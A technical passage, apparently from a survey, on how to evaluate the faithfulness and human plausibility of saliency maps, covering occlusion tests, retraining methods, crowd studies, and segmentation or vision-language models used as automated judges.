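Here $x$ is the picture, $z$ is standard normal noise, $m$ is a mask with values between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies the noise and the mask pixel by pixel, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. With $\sigma$ at 0.25, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 where the mask is 1 and 0.05 where it is 0.2. Singla and Feizi preferred noise to black because ordinary ImageNet networks have never trained on pictures with black areas. Their masks were also imprecise, so a black fill would have deleted parts of the picture that should have been kept.

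For drakes, accuracy dropped by at least 41.5 points for spurious regions and at most 4.6 points for core ones. Accuracy was measured over 65 pictures for each feature, not as a score for one picture, so the drops correspond to at least 27 pictures for spurious regions and at most 3 for core ones.

Masks of different sizes let in different amounts of noise, which could have caused some of the difference. Singla and Feizi therefore repeated the comparison with the average amount of noise matched, and found similar trends. In 34 of the 93 categories with a spurious feature, disturbing at least one spurious feature caused a drop at least 20 points larger than disturbing some core feature did. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious feature with the least damaging core one.

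They also disturbed all of a category's spurious regions at once. The network classified triumphal arches and ostriches perfectly in the original pictures. At $\sigma = 2$, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches. It therefore depended much more on the surroundings to recognise ostriches, which could not be seen from its accuracy on the original pictures.

The evidence that the network relies on the water around a drake is stronger than the evidence that it ignores the bird's head. At $\sigma = 0.25$ the picture's content remains visible, so a network could rely on the head and still recognise it through the noise. The same amount of noise may also disrupt smooth water more than patterned feathers.

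This test also relies on people, because the workers' labels determine which features are called "core" and which "spurious". If workers mislabelled a feature, researchers would measure the drop in accuracy correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from it. The masks came from a different network, the one trained to resist misleading changes, so the experiment tested what the standard network depends on but did not check whether that network's own saliency maps were right.

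### Pictures unlike the training data

A picture with a grey rectangle in it is unlike anything most networks have trained on, and their scores for unfamiliar input can be meaningless. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a handwritten-digit classifier that gave pure noise a confidence of 91%. If covering a region lowers the score, the region may have contained evidence the network used, or the covered image may be too unfamiliar for the network to score reliably.

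*Pixel flipping*, a common form of the test, mixes the two causes of a drop in the score. Researchers replace pixels in order of saliency, starting with the highest, and prefer the method whose order makes the score fall fastest. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) added randomly chosen pixels to the comparison and found that the score falls both because informative pixels disappear and because isolated replaced pixels make the picture look strange. Saliency methods differ in how many isolated pixels they select, so a control region corrects for the second effect only if its pixels are scattered in the same way.

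The colour used to replace pixels can change which method scores best. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) compared four saliency methods on 10,000 small pictures, replacing pixels once with the dataset's average colour and once with random colours. With the average colour, the best method was gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient. With random colours, it was SHAP, which estimates how much each pixel contributes in combination with others. Part of the reason is that the average colour doesn't fully erase edges. If researchers use it to replace all the pixels along a ship's outline, the outline remains in a different colour, whereas random colours destroy it more thoroughly.

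One of several proposed remedies for unfamiliar pictures is to have a generative model paint over the region with something plausible. Qiu and colleagues object that this is slow and that a picture can look plausible to people without resembling the training data. Painting over the region also replaces the evidence instead of removing it, so the score will barely move if the model paints another duck where the duck was.

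Another option is to discard pictures that look too unfamiliar, but someone then has to choose a cut-off, and all the pictures that pass it count equally. Qiu and colleagues instead multiply the score by a weight for familiarity:

$$p(c, \text{familiar} \mid x') = p(\text{familiar} \mid x')\; p(c \mid \text{familiar}, x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered picture and $c$ is the category. They estimate the weight from how closely the picture's features resemble those of the nearest category. The weight is 1 if the altered picture resembles a category at least as closely as the original does, and 0 if it resembles one no more closely than a completely grey picture does. They designed this weighting for saliency methods that cover parts of a picture, and extended the idea to a test of faithfulness.

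Covering the bird removes the features that made the picture resemble a category, so the weight falls even if the cover looks perfectly natural. Multiplying a score of 0.40 by a weight of 0.5 gives 0.20, which counts some of the lost evidence twice, once in the score and once in the weight.

### The size and shape of the cover

A larger cover usually removes more evidence, so a method that highlights half the picture has an advantage over one that highlights a tenth. Researchers can avoid this by covering the same area for every method, but then they have to choose the area. Many use a series of covers instead. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) averages the drop over $L$ steps:

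$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x^{(k)})\big]$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps. If the score goes from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 in three steps, the drops are 0, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60, and the AOPC is 0.35. A map that removes the same regions in a worse order, with scores of 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30, has an AOPC of 0.24.

The average still depends on what researchers remove at each step. As *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) explains, AOPC covers square blocks, while a similar measure removes single pixels in order of saliency. Covering blocks suits methods with smooth maps, such as Grad-CAM, while removing scattered pixels suits methods with grainy maps because it disturbs fine texture across the whole picture.

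Tomsett and colleagues also removed the least salient pixels first, so the best method was the one whose removals did the least damage. This roughly reversed the ranking. The top methods now included a baseline edge detector that uses no information about the network. Its lowest-scoring pixels lie in large areas of uniform colour, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information that the network needs.

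The outline of a cover can reveal the object beneath it. If researchers blank out exactly the pixels of a duck, a network may still recognise the duck from the shape of the hole. A rectangular cover avoids this but also hides some of the surrounding water. Researchers can see how much the outline matters by trying both covers and, as a control, covering a rectangle of the same size that contains only water.

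### Redundant and interacting regions

The picture with two birds is an example of redundant evidence, where either of two regions is enough. The opposite also occurs, when a network needs two regions together, such as a bird's head and its webbed feet. Suppose a network's scores for two such pictures are as follows:

| What is visible | Either region is enough | Both regions are needed |
|---|---|---|
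| Both regions | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only region A | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Only region B | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Covering A alone lowers the network's score by 0.01 in the first picture and 0.80 in the second, although the network uses A in both. Adding the separate drops for A and B doesn't help, because the sums are 0.02 and 1.60, while covering both regions together lowers the score by 0.85 in each picture.

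Redundancy is probably common with saliency maps like Grad-CAM's. Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) note in *Region-CAM* that such maps tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object. If the map highlights a duck's head, covering that region leaves the body visible, which may be enough for the network to recognise the duck.

One remedy is to uncover the regions in every possible order and average each region's effect, which gives its Shapley value. In the first picture, uncovering A first raises the score by 0.84 and uncovering it second raises it by 0.01, so its value is 0.425. In the second picture the increases are 0.05 and 0.80, and the value is again 0.425. A gets proper credit in both cases, but the value alone isn't enough to tell the cases apart. The scores in the table are enough, but a full table for ten regions would need 1,024 versions of the picture, so researchers usually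 have to work with a sample.

Dividing a joint effect among the factors that produce it can also be misleading. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give an example from lending in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to the short history and the heavy credit use, so a notice giving the two main reasons for a refusal would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason.

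### Retraining after removal

The most thorough way to deal with the unfamiliarity of altered pictures is to train on them. In ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, researchers compute a saliency map for every picture, remove a share of the most salient pixels, such as the top 10%, and train a new network from scratch on what remains. If the maps marked the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original. Because it was trained on pictures with gaps, the drop in accuracy should not come from the gaps being unfamiliar.

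Tomsett and colleagues left ROAR out of their study because training a new network for every method and percentage takes a great deal of computing, and because a single score for a whole method can't show whether a particular map is right.

A deeper problem is that the new network isn't the one whose maps researchers want to evaluate, and it can learn to use evidence that the original didn't use. If the original relied on water and the maps correctly marked the water, the new network can learn to recognise ducks by their heads. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so a faithful method would score badly. The new network can also learn to use the shape of the gaps if they follow the object's outline. Retraining therefore reduces the problem of unfamiliarity but worsens the problem of redundancy.

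Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, evaluate saliency maps without removing any part of an image. They put four pictures into a two-by-two mosaic, two of the category in question and two of other categories, and compute a saliency map for the whole mosaic. One of their measures, precision, is the share of positive saliency that lies on the two matching pictures. It needs no fill and no new network. But if a matching picture shows a duck on a lake, the lake also counts as correct, so a map that highlights only water could get a perfect score. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a map that highlights a single pixel could too.

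### Do automated tests rank methods as people do?

People judge something other than faithfulness, so even a perfect test of faithfulness may not agree with them. *Saliency-Bench* (2023) therefore lists human judgement among measures of alignment with people and deletion tests among measures of faithfulness. However, if the two kinds of measure ranked methods in the same order, researchers could avoid paying annotators.

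Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues compared them directly with about 3,200 crowd workers. They adapted a game in which one player gradually reveals a picture and the other guesses what it shows. Workers first saw the 5% of pixels that a saliency method ranked highest, then chose from several labels or "I don't know". If they were wrong or unsure, they saw more. A method did well if people recognised the object early. The pictures showed 30 kinds of food and 95 kinds of animal, and ten workers judged each combination of picture and method.

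The researchers then ran four automated tests on the same maps. These are the rankings for food:

| Test | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | SmoothGrad | Plain gradient | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Keep only the top pixels, same network | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Remove the top pixels and retrain | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Remove the bottom pixels and retrain | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
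| Remove the top pixels, same network | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of a picture. No automated test exactly reproduced the people's ranking on either set of pictures. Keeping the top pixels came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.9 for both food and animals. Removing the top pixels without retraining was furthest off, at 0.0 for food and 0.3 for animals. With only five entries, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the differences among the better tests mean little.

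The close match for keeping the top pixels is unsurprising, because the network then does the same task as the workers. This test is the third version of the occlusion test with the original network as the recogniser. The poor result for removal is probably due more to the shape of the covered area than to the maps. On the food pictures, removing random pixels hurt the network's performance more than removing the ones that Grad-CAM ranked highest, but random pixels are unlikely to matter more. Grad-CAM's pixels form a compact patch, while removing random ones leaves specks across the image. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues compare the specks to the noise used in attacks on classifiers.

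The retraining results also call for some caution. Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues removed pixels from the training pictures but tested the new networks on complete ones, which brings back some of the mismatch between training and test pictures that retraining is supposed to remove.

One of the disagreements was much sharper with text. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) recruited 800 workers and showed them only the 5 to 40 most salient words of a film review or news item. Half of the workers judged texts that the model had classified correctly. The majority of five answers decided whether people could recognise each text's category. The table compares the results for film reviews with two automated measures from an earlier study. *Sufficiency* is how much the model's score falls when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. *Comprehensiveness*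 is how much the score falls when those words are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | People's score (%) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 82.3 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Attention weights, all layers | 78.5 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
| DeepLIFT | 53.5 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 52.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Random words | 42.9 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
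| LIME | 39.0 | 0.06 | 0.32 |

LIME was the best method by both automated measures but the worst by people's scores, below even random words. The rank correlation between people's scores and the automated measures is exactly zero for sufficiency and about 0.1 for comprehensiveness. These correlations are low mostly because of LIME. Without it, they rise to 0.6 for sufficiency and 0.8 for comprehensiveness.

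LIME has an advantage in the automated tests because it finds important words by removing words and observing the output, which is almost what the tests measure. Its result with people may simply be due to how it was run. The crowd study used a software library's default settings, and the earlier study may have run LIME differently, so the two columns may not describe the same maps.

A retraining measure ranked the methods in the same order as people did, but it covered only three of them, and two rankings of three methods agree by chance one time in six.

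People also sometimes did worse when they saw more of a review. Workers recognised one review as negative from its top 5 and 10 words but not from its top 20. For integrated gradients, this kind of reversal happened with 28 of 100 film reviews. Lu, Li and colleagues consider it rare with pictures, where a cat that people recognise from 5% of the pixels is usually still recognisable at 10%. The problem is bigger for tests on text because words can change each other's meaning.

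### Do automated tests agree with each other?

If a test ranks saliency methods differently for every picture, its average is a poor guide to how they will rank on the next one. Tomsett and colleagues measured this consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, treating each picture as an annotator who ranks the methods. The highest value in any version of their tests was 0.48, well below the 0.65 they give as a common minimum for reliability. Including the edge detector, which came near the bottom for most pictures, raised that value from 0.37. The study used one small network and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so it shows only that such tests can be unreliable.

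Fresz and colleagues ran the same check on their mosaics and obtained values between 0.49 and 0.85 for ImageNet. No people took part here either, so these values measure agreement between mosaics, not agreement with annotators. Some of the agreement may again come from one unusual method. Most of their measures cover only the four methods that also give negative scores, and one of these, B-cos, gives hardly any. B-cos therefore did consistently badly on a measure that rewards correctly placed negative saliency, which makes the rankings look more stable. The measures usually ranked the methods differently, and no method did well on all of them.

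Better measurement may not remove such conflicts. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three common criteria can reverse each other's rankings even when researchers calculate all of them without error. They constructed a score of 20 that depends on four features. Removing the features one at a time costs 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compared three explanations, each of which predicts these four drops and selects the two features it ranks highest:

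| Features selected | Error in the predicted drops | Score lost if only these remain | Score lost without these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best by one criterion (in bold). The first predicts every single drop perfectly, yet its two features are nearly worthless on their own, because feature 1 matters only in combination with others. The score is artificial, so this example doesn't show how often real networks cause such reversals, but it does show that "most faithful" has no single meaning until researchers decide what a map is supposed to represent.

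For Shanklin and colleagues, that decision depends on what the explanation is for. Someone looking for shortcuts wants to know what the network depends on, and should cover the highlighted region and, separately, the object. Someone who wants to replace annotators needs to know whether the highlighted region is enough to recognise the object, and should show it to a second recogniser. Either test is worth repeating with another fill and another shape of cover before ranking methods, since changing either can change which method ranks first.

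## Segmentation and vision-language models as annotators

Occlusion tests measure how the model's output changes when parts of the image are hidden, so they don't show whether the highlighted region is on the object, which is what annotators judge. Researchers can automate that judgement in three ways. They can use a segmentation model to outline the object, then compute how well the outline matches the map. They can have a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, judge the map directly. They can also train a model on past human ratings to predict how people would rate a new map.

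### Outlines from a noun phrase

*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in a picture. Researchers can then calculate what share of a saliency map's highlight lies inside the outlines and accept the map if the share is more than half. This automates CRAYON's question about the bird and applies the same explicit threshold to every map. If the picture shows two birds, SAM 3 should outline both, so a map that highlights only one still passes. The model doesn't take the saliency map as input, so its outlines are independent of the map and researchers can reuse them for any later map.

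On a benchmark with a very wide range of phrases, SAM 3 scored 54.1 and people scored an estimated 72.8. The score combines how well they outline objects that are in the picture (about 66 for SAM 3 and 77 for people) with how well they recognise whether the object is there at all (0.82 and 0.94, where 0 is no better than guessing). If the dataset's labels already guarantee that the object is present, only the gap in outlining matters. The gap in recognition also matters for maps of wrong predictions, because the predicted object may not be in the picture. Many of the benchmark's phrases are rare or deliberately misleading, so SAM 3 probably does better on birds and dogs.

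Researchers need to choose the phrase carefully because it can be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues give the examples of "mouse", which can be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. For ImageNet's "admiral", researchers should ask for a butterfly. They also can't reuse one model's confidence threshold for another. *SpurLens* (2025) found that the object detector GroundingDINO gave high scores to many images, while YOLO World, another detector, gave almost all of them a score near zero.

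As with boxes, people can check masks much faster than they can draw them. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics project that used SAM 3, reviewing a mask took 10.4 seconds and drawing one took about 90. Reviewers still had to correct around 30% of the masks and rejected 4.4%. Someone who corrects a mask may also keep too much of it, as the students did when they corrected the parsers' output.

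Colours, textures and spatial relations are harder to outline than objects. In *VIGOR*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) used several tools to propose regions for such concepts. Three vision-language models each chose the best of five proposals or rejected them all, and the researchers kept a region if at least two models chose it. Three models choosing at random among the six options would still agree on a region 37% of the time, so evidence of the regions' quality has to come from people.

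Three people reviewed 500 of the results, and 82.6% of their ratings were positive. Each reviewer considered between 9% and 20% of the models' accepted regions wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models erred towards rejection, because 55.8% of their mistakes were wrong rejections. But judging by one reviewer's figures, the models made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections, so this tendency is weak.

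### Asking a vision-language model about the map

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, had two models score Grad-CAM maps from 0, for random attention, to 5, for perfect attention. The models received the classifier's predicted label and a picture in which everything outside the highlighted region was black. For comparison, they also scored ordinary heatmaps laid over the picture. The researchers scored the same 200 images themselves and correlated their average scores with the models' scores:

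| Model | Blacked-out picture | Heatmap overlay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The researchers' scores correlated at 0.71 with each other, but this comparison favours the models. An average of several people's scores is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to match. If every pair of researchers correlated at 0.71, one of them would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of two others. The reference is also narrow because the raters had designed the pipeline and may have shared an idea of what a good map looks like.

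The display made a difference for Gemini, probably because a heatmap hides part of the object, as CRAYON's pilot study had found with people. The threshold for blacking out the picture mattered even more. When Nguyen and colleagues raised it from 0.4 to 0.6, Gemini's correlation rose from 0.50 to 0.64. But they compared the thresholds on the same 200 images, so 0.64 is probably too high. Shorter and longer prompts gave 0.52 and 0.53, too close to 0.50 to tell apart with so few images.

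Blacking out the background also makes the question similar to the occlusion test with a second recogniser, so a map that covers the bird and half the pond could score highly.

In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 networks to distinguish cats from dogs, some of them on data with a red dot in the corner of every cat picture. For each network, they calculated the share of 20 images that the network misclassified or the judge scored low. This share correlated with the type of training at 0.70 (ignoring the sign, which depends on how the types are numbered). The result is encouraging because they knew which networks had seen the dot. But the measure mixes the judge's scores with the networks' own mistakes, and it is much easier to tell a dot in the corner from a cat than to tell the grass between a dog's legs from the dog.

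### Results with newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both date from 2024, and later models do much better on most visual tasks. Several studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, altered features inside an image generator and asked people what had changed in the pictures. Annotators didn't know which alteration they were looking at. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a vision-language model from 2026, then labelled the same pictures with the same instructions. Three people had labelled every item in five of the experiments, so the model's average agreement with each person can be compared with their agreement with each other:

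| What the alteration was meant to do | Items | Model and annotator agree | Two annotators agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a cat at different stages of generation | 72 | 93% | 90% |
| Make a cat appear or disappear | 144 | 87% | 85% |
| Change the reading of an ambiguous word | 60 | 83% | 87% |
| Move an object to the other side | 960 | 72% | 74% |
| Turn a baseball bat into an unrecognisable stick | 288 | 49% | 79% |

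In the first four experiments, the model agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. In the last experiment, the annotators judged that 114 pictures still showed something stick-like but no longer a recognisable baseball bat, while the model labelled 53 of these as a clear bat. This disagreement changed the main result: the most successful alteration removed the bat's identity but kept its shape in 87.5% of pictures according to the annotators, but in only 37.5% according to the model.

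The model and the annotators also saw the prompt and the unaltered picture, so both had reason to expect a bat. The model may have relied more on that expectation, although the study didn't test this. A judge of saliency maps is in a similar position because it usually knows the category and may see enough of the scene to guess the object.

Mazur and colleagues' agreement rates don't carry over to saliency maps, because their task used whole pictures without heatmaps, and judging a map requires the model to work out what the colours cover. Their method of comparison is still useful, as is their finding that a model can match people on four questions and fail badly on a fifth. Across all ten of their experiments, every comparison between conditions kept its direction when the model's labels replaced the human ones, but one difference shrank from 7.9 percentage points to 2.5 and was no longer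 significant. Such labels may therefore be good enough to detect a large difference between two saliency methods but not a small one.

*LatentLens* (2026) gave GPT-5 a task closer to judging a highlight. GPT-5 saw a picture with a red box around one region and judged whether candidate words fitted that region. The paper also tried adding an enlarged crop and explaining the task in different ways. GPT-5 was more reliable with single words than with full sentences, where it more often found associations that weren't there. A short question about one named object is therefore probably safer than asking whether a map is "reasonable".

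*OpenVAM* (2026) tested an automatic score for written explanations of which parts of a picture stand out to people. The score's correlation with average human ratings was 0.62 for one model's explanations, 0.68 for another's, and 0.71 for all 200 explanations together. The combined figure may be higher because it also reflects the difference in quality between the two models. The researchers still used human ratings as their main evidence.

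### Training a model on human ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues used the ratings in PASTA to train an automatic metric, the PASTA-score. An existing image encoder turns each image and its heatmap into a list of numbers. A small network then uses these numbers and the category to predict the most common of the five human ratings. The training and test data shared no images or explanation methods, so the metric was tested only on new ones.

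The best version reached a weighted kappa of 0.47 on whether an explanation was consistent with the annotator's own, compared with 0.85 for people. On whether the explanation was easy to understand, the figures were 0.24 and 0.73. The human figures are inflated, as explained earlier, so the real gap is smaller, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether there is a gap at all.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also compared the PASTA-score with the gaze benchmark HSI on three methods, two of which were not in the metric's training data. They describe the rankings as consistent, but RISE comes first in HSI and second by the PASTA-score, narrowly behind Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation is last in both, though three methods are too few to show much.

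A trained metric becomes less trustworthy when researchers optimise maps for it. Kazmierczak and colleagues changed RISE so that it favoured masks with a high PASTA-score. Giving the PASTA-score moderate weight slightly improved how well the maps located objects. When only the PASTA-score counted, the maps highlighted areas with no apparent relevance and missed relevant ones. The metric also gave higher scores to large heatmaps, which is consistent with the annotators rating sparse maps slightly lower.

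A model's imitation of human data can look more human than the real data. In *From Scene to Object* (2026), evaluators saw 60 heatmaps of real drivers' gaze and 60 from a model trained to predict it. They judged 88% of the model's heatmaps to be human, but only 56% of the real ones. The model had probably learned typical gaze patterns and left out individual quirks. A metric trained on the most common rating can lose disagreement between annotators in the same way, so it can't show which maps they would disagree about.

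Training on yes-or-no decisions may work better than training on ratings. To build SAM 3's dataset, Carion and colleagues had people accept or reject outlines, then trained vision-language models on those decisions to do the same. In a test on SAM 3's own output, using these models as checkers raised its score from 54.0 to 62.3, closing nearly half the gap to human performance. Researchers could train a model to judge saliency maps in the same way using CRAYON's answers, but heatmaps have less definite edges than outlines.

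### Which errors come from people and which are new

Even an automatic annotator that reproduces human labels perfectly can't show what the model being explained used. If the annotator learned from people who confuse Mary Magdalene with the Virgin Mary, it will probably confuse them too. It will probably also favour large heatmaps, as people do.

Machines are more likely than people to infer a missing object from its surroundings. When *SpurLens* asked Qwen2-VL to describe pictures in detail, the model wrongly mentioned the target object in 8.8% of pictures with the object's usual surroundings, but in only 1.4% of pictures without them. Suppose a saliency map highlights only a lake, and the model judging the map is given the predicted category, "waterbird". If the model infers a bird from the lake, it will approve the map. Such mistakes mainly affect maps that miss the object, which are the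 ones researchers most need to find. SAM 3 may make similar mistakes, because it uses the whole picture to decide whether an object is present.

The judge may also share errors with the model under test. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to check the visual details in explanations written by three models, including GPT-4o itself. A useful check should score explanations of correct answers higher than explanations of wrong ones. For questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about their own photographs, the difference was 0.24 for LLaVA, 0.04 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.02 for GPT-4o. Shared errors could explain the small difference for GPT-4o, but the difference for Qwen2.5-VL was nearly as small, so better models may simply make mistakes that are harder to detect. Using a judge from a different model family is a sensible precaution, but that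 judge may have learned the same associations from similar pictures.

*VIGOR* has a less obvious overlap. Chen and colleagues argue that the judges' results aren't circular because the judges only selected regions that other tools had proposed, but some of those proposals came from the attention maps of vision-language models, particularly for colours and edges. The benchmark's main test then scores such models' attention maps against the selected regions. For basic properties such as colours and edges, one model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 39.6 with attention maps and 16.0 with Grad-CAM. For objects, the scores were closer, at 36.2 and 19.2. Attention maps may be better than Grad-CAM, but a reference made partly from attention maps would also favour them.

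### Checking a machine annotator

Researchers should fix the judge's version, prompt, display and threshold before they compare its judgements with people's. If they want to try several settings, they need to do so on a separate set of pictures, or they will pick whichever setting happens to suit the test pictures.

People who provide the reference judgements shouldn't have built the judge or seen its answers. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people saliency maps and other displays with and without a text explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised their trust in the predictions by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. *VisExMEM* (2026) has a useful design for such a study. Its raters don't know which system produced an explanation, the order varies, and they lock in their first answers before seeing any highlighted regions.

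A random sample may contain very few maps that are off the object. Researchers can instead sample separately from the maps that the machine accepted and rejected. Suppose it accepts 8,600 of 10,000 maps. People then judge 200 maps from each group, without knowing which group a map came from:

| Machine's label | Share of all maps | People say "on the object" | People say "off the object" |
|---|---|---|---|
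| On the object | 86% | 190 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| Off the object | 14% | 50 of 200 | 150 of 200 |

If $a$ is the share of maps that the machine accepted, the estimated share that people would accept is

$$a\,P(\text{people yes} \mid \text{machine yes}) + (1-a)\,P(\text{people yes} \mid \text{machine no})$$

which is 0.86 × 0.95 + 0.14 × 0.25, or 85.2%, with a margin of about ±2.7 points. Judging 400 random maps without the machine would give a margin of ±3.5 points. The machine therefore improves the estimate even though researchers don't trust its individual labels.

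In this example, the machine agrees with people on 92% of all maps. But 14.8% of the maps are off the object and the machine rejects only 10.5%, so it misses 29% of the off-object maps, which may be the ones researchers are looking for. Researchers should report this miss rate separately, and for each saliency method, because accepting one method's off-object maps more often than another's would distort the comparison.

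At least two people should judge each map in the sample, because 92% is hard to interpret unless we know how often people agree with each other. A fair comparison, which Mazur and colleagues made, is between the machine's agreement with individual annotators and the annotators' agreement among themselves. Researchers should repeat this comparison separately for maps that people judged to be off the object, where the machine is most likely to do worse than people.

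Cases where the model and the human annotator disagree should be rechecked, because the human can be wrong. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined difficult images with several suggested labels in random order and without their sources. They accepted GPT-4o's label, alone or alongside the original, in about half of the cases where it had differed from the earlier human label. But researchers who recheck only the disagreements will overestimate the model's accuracy, because they miss the mistakes it shares with people. They should also recheck some of the maps on which both agreed.

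Finally, researchers should test the judge on random maps and maps from other images, mixed in with real ones. *VIGOR* shows why the results need a baseline for each type of concept. Random maps scored 5.0 for objects but 17.7 for actions and spatial relations, so a score of 20 would be well above the baseline for objects but only slightly above it for actions and relations. For a judge that answers yes or no, the most informative control is a map that highlights only the object's usual surroundings, such as the water beside a duck. If the judge often accepts these maps, researchers should use object outlines instead or have people judge the maps.
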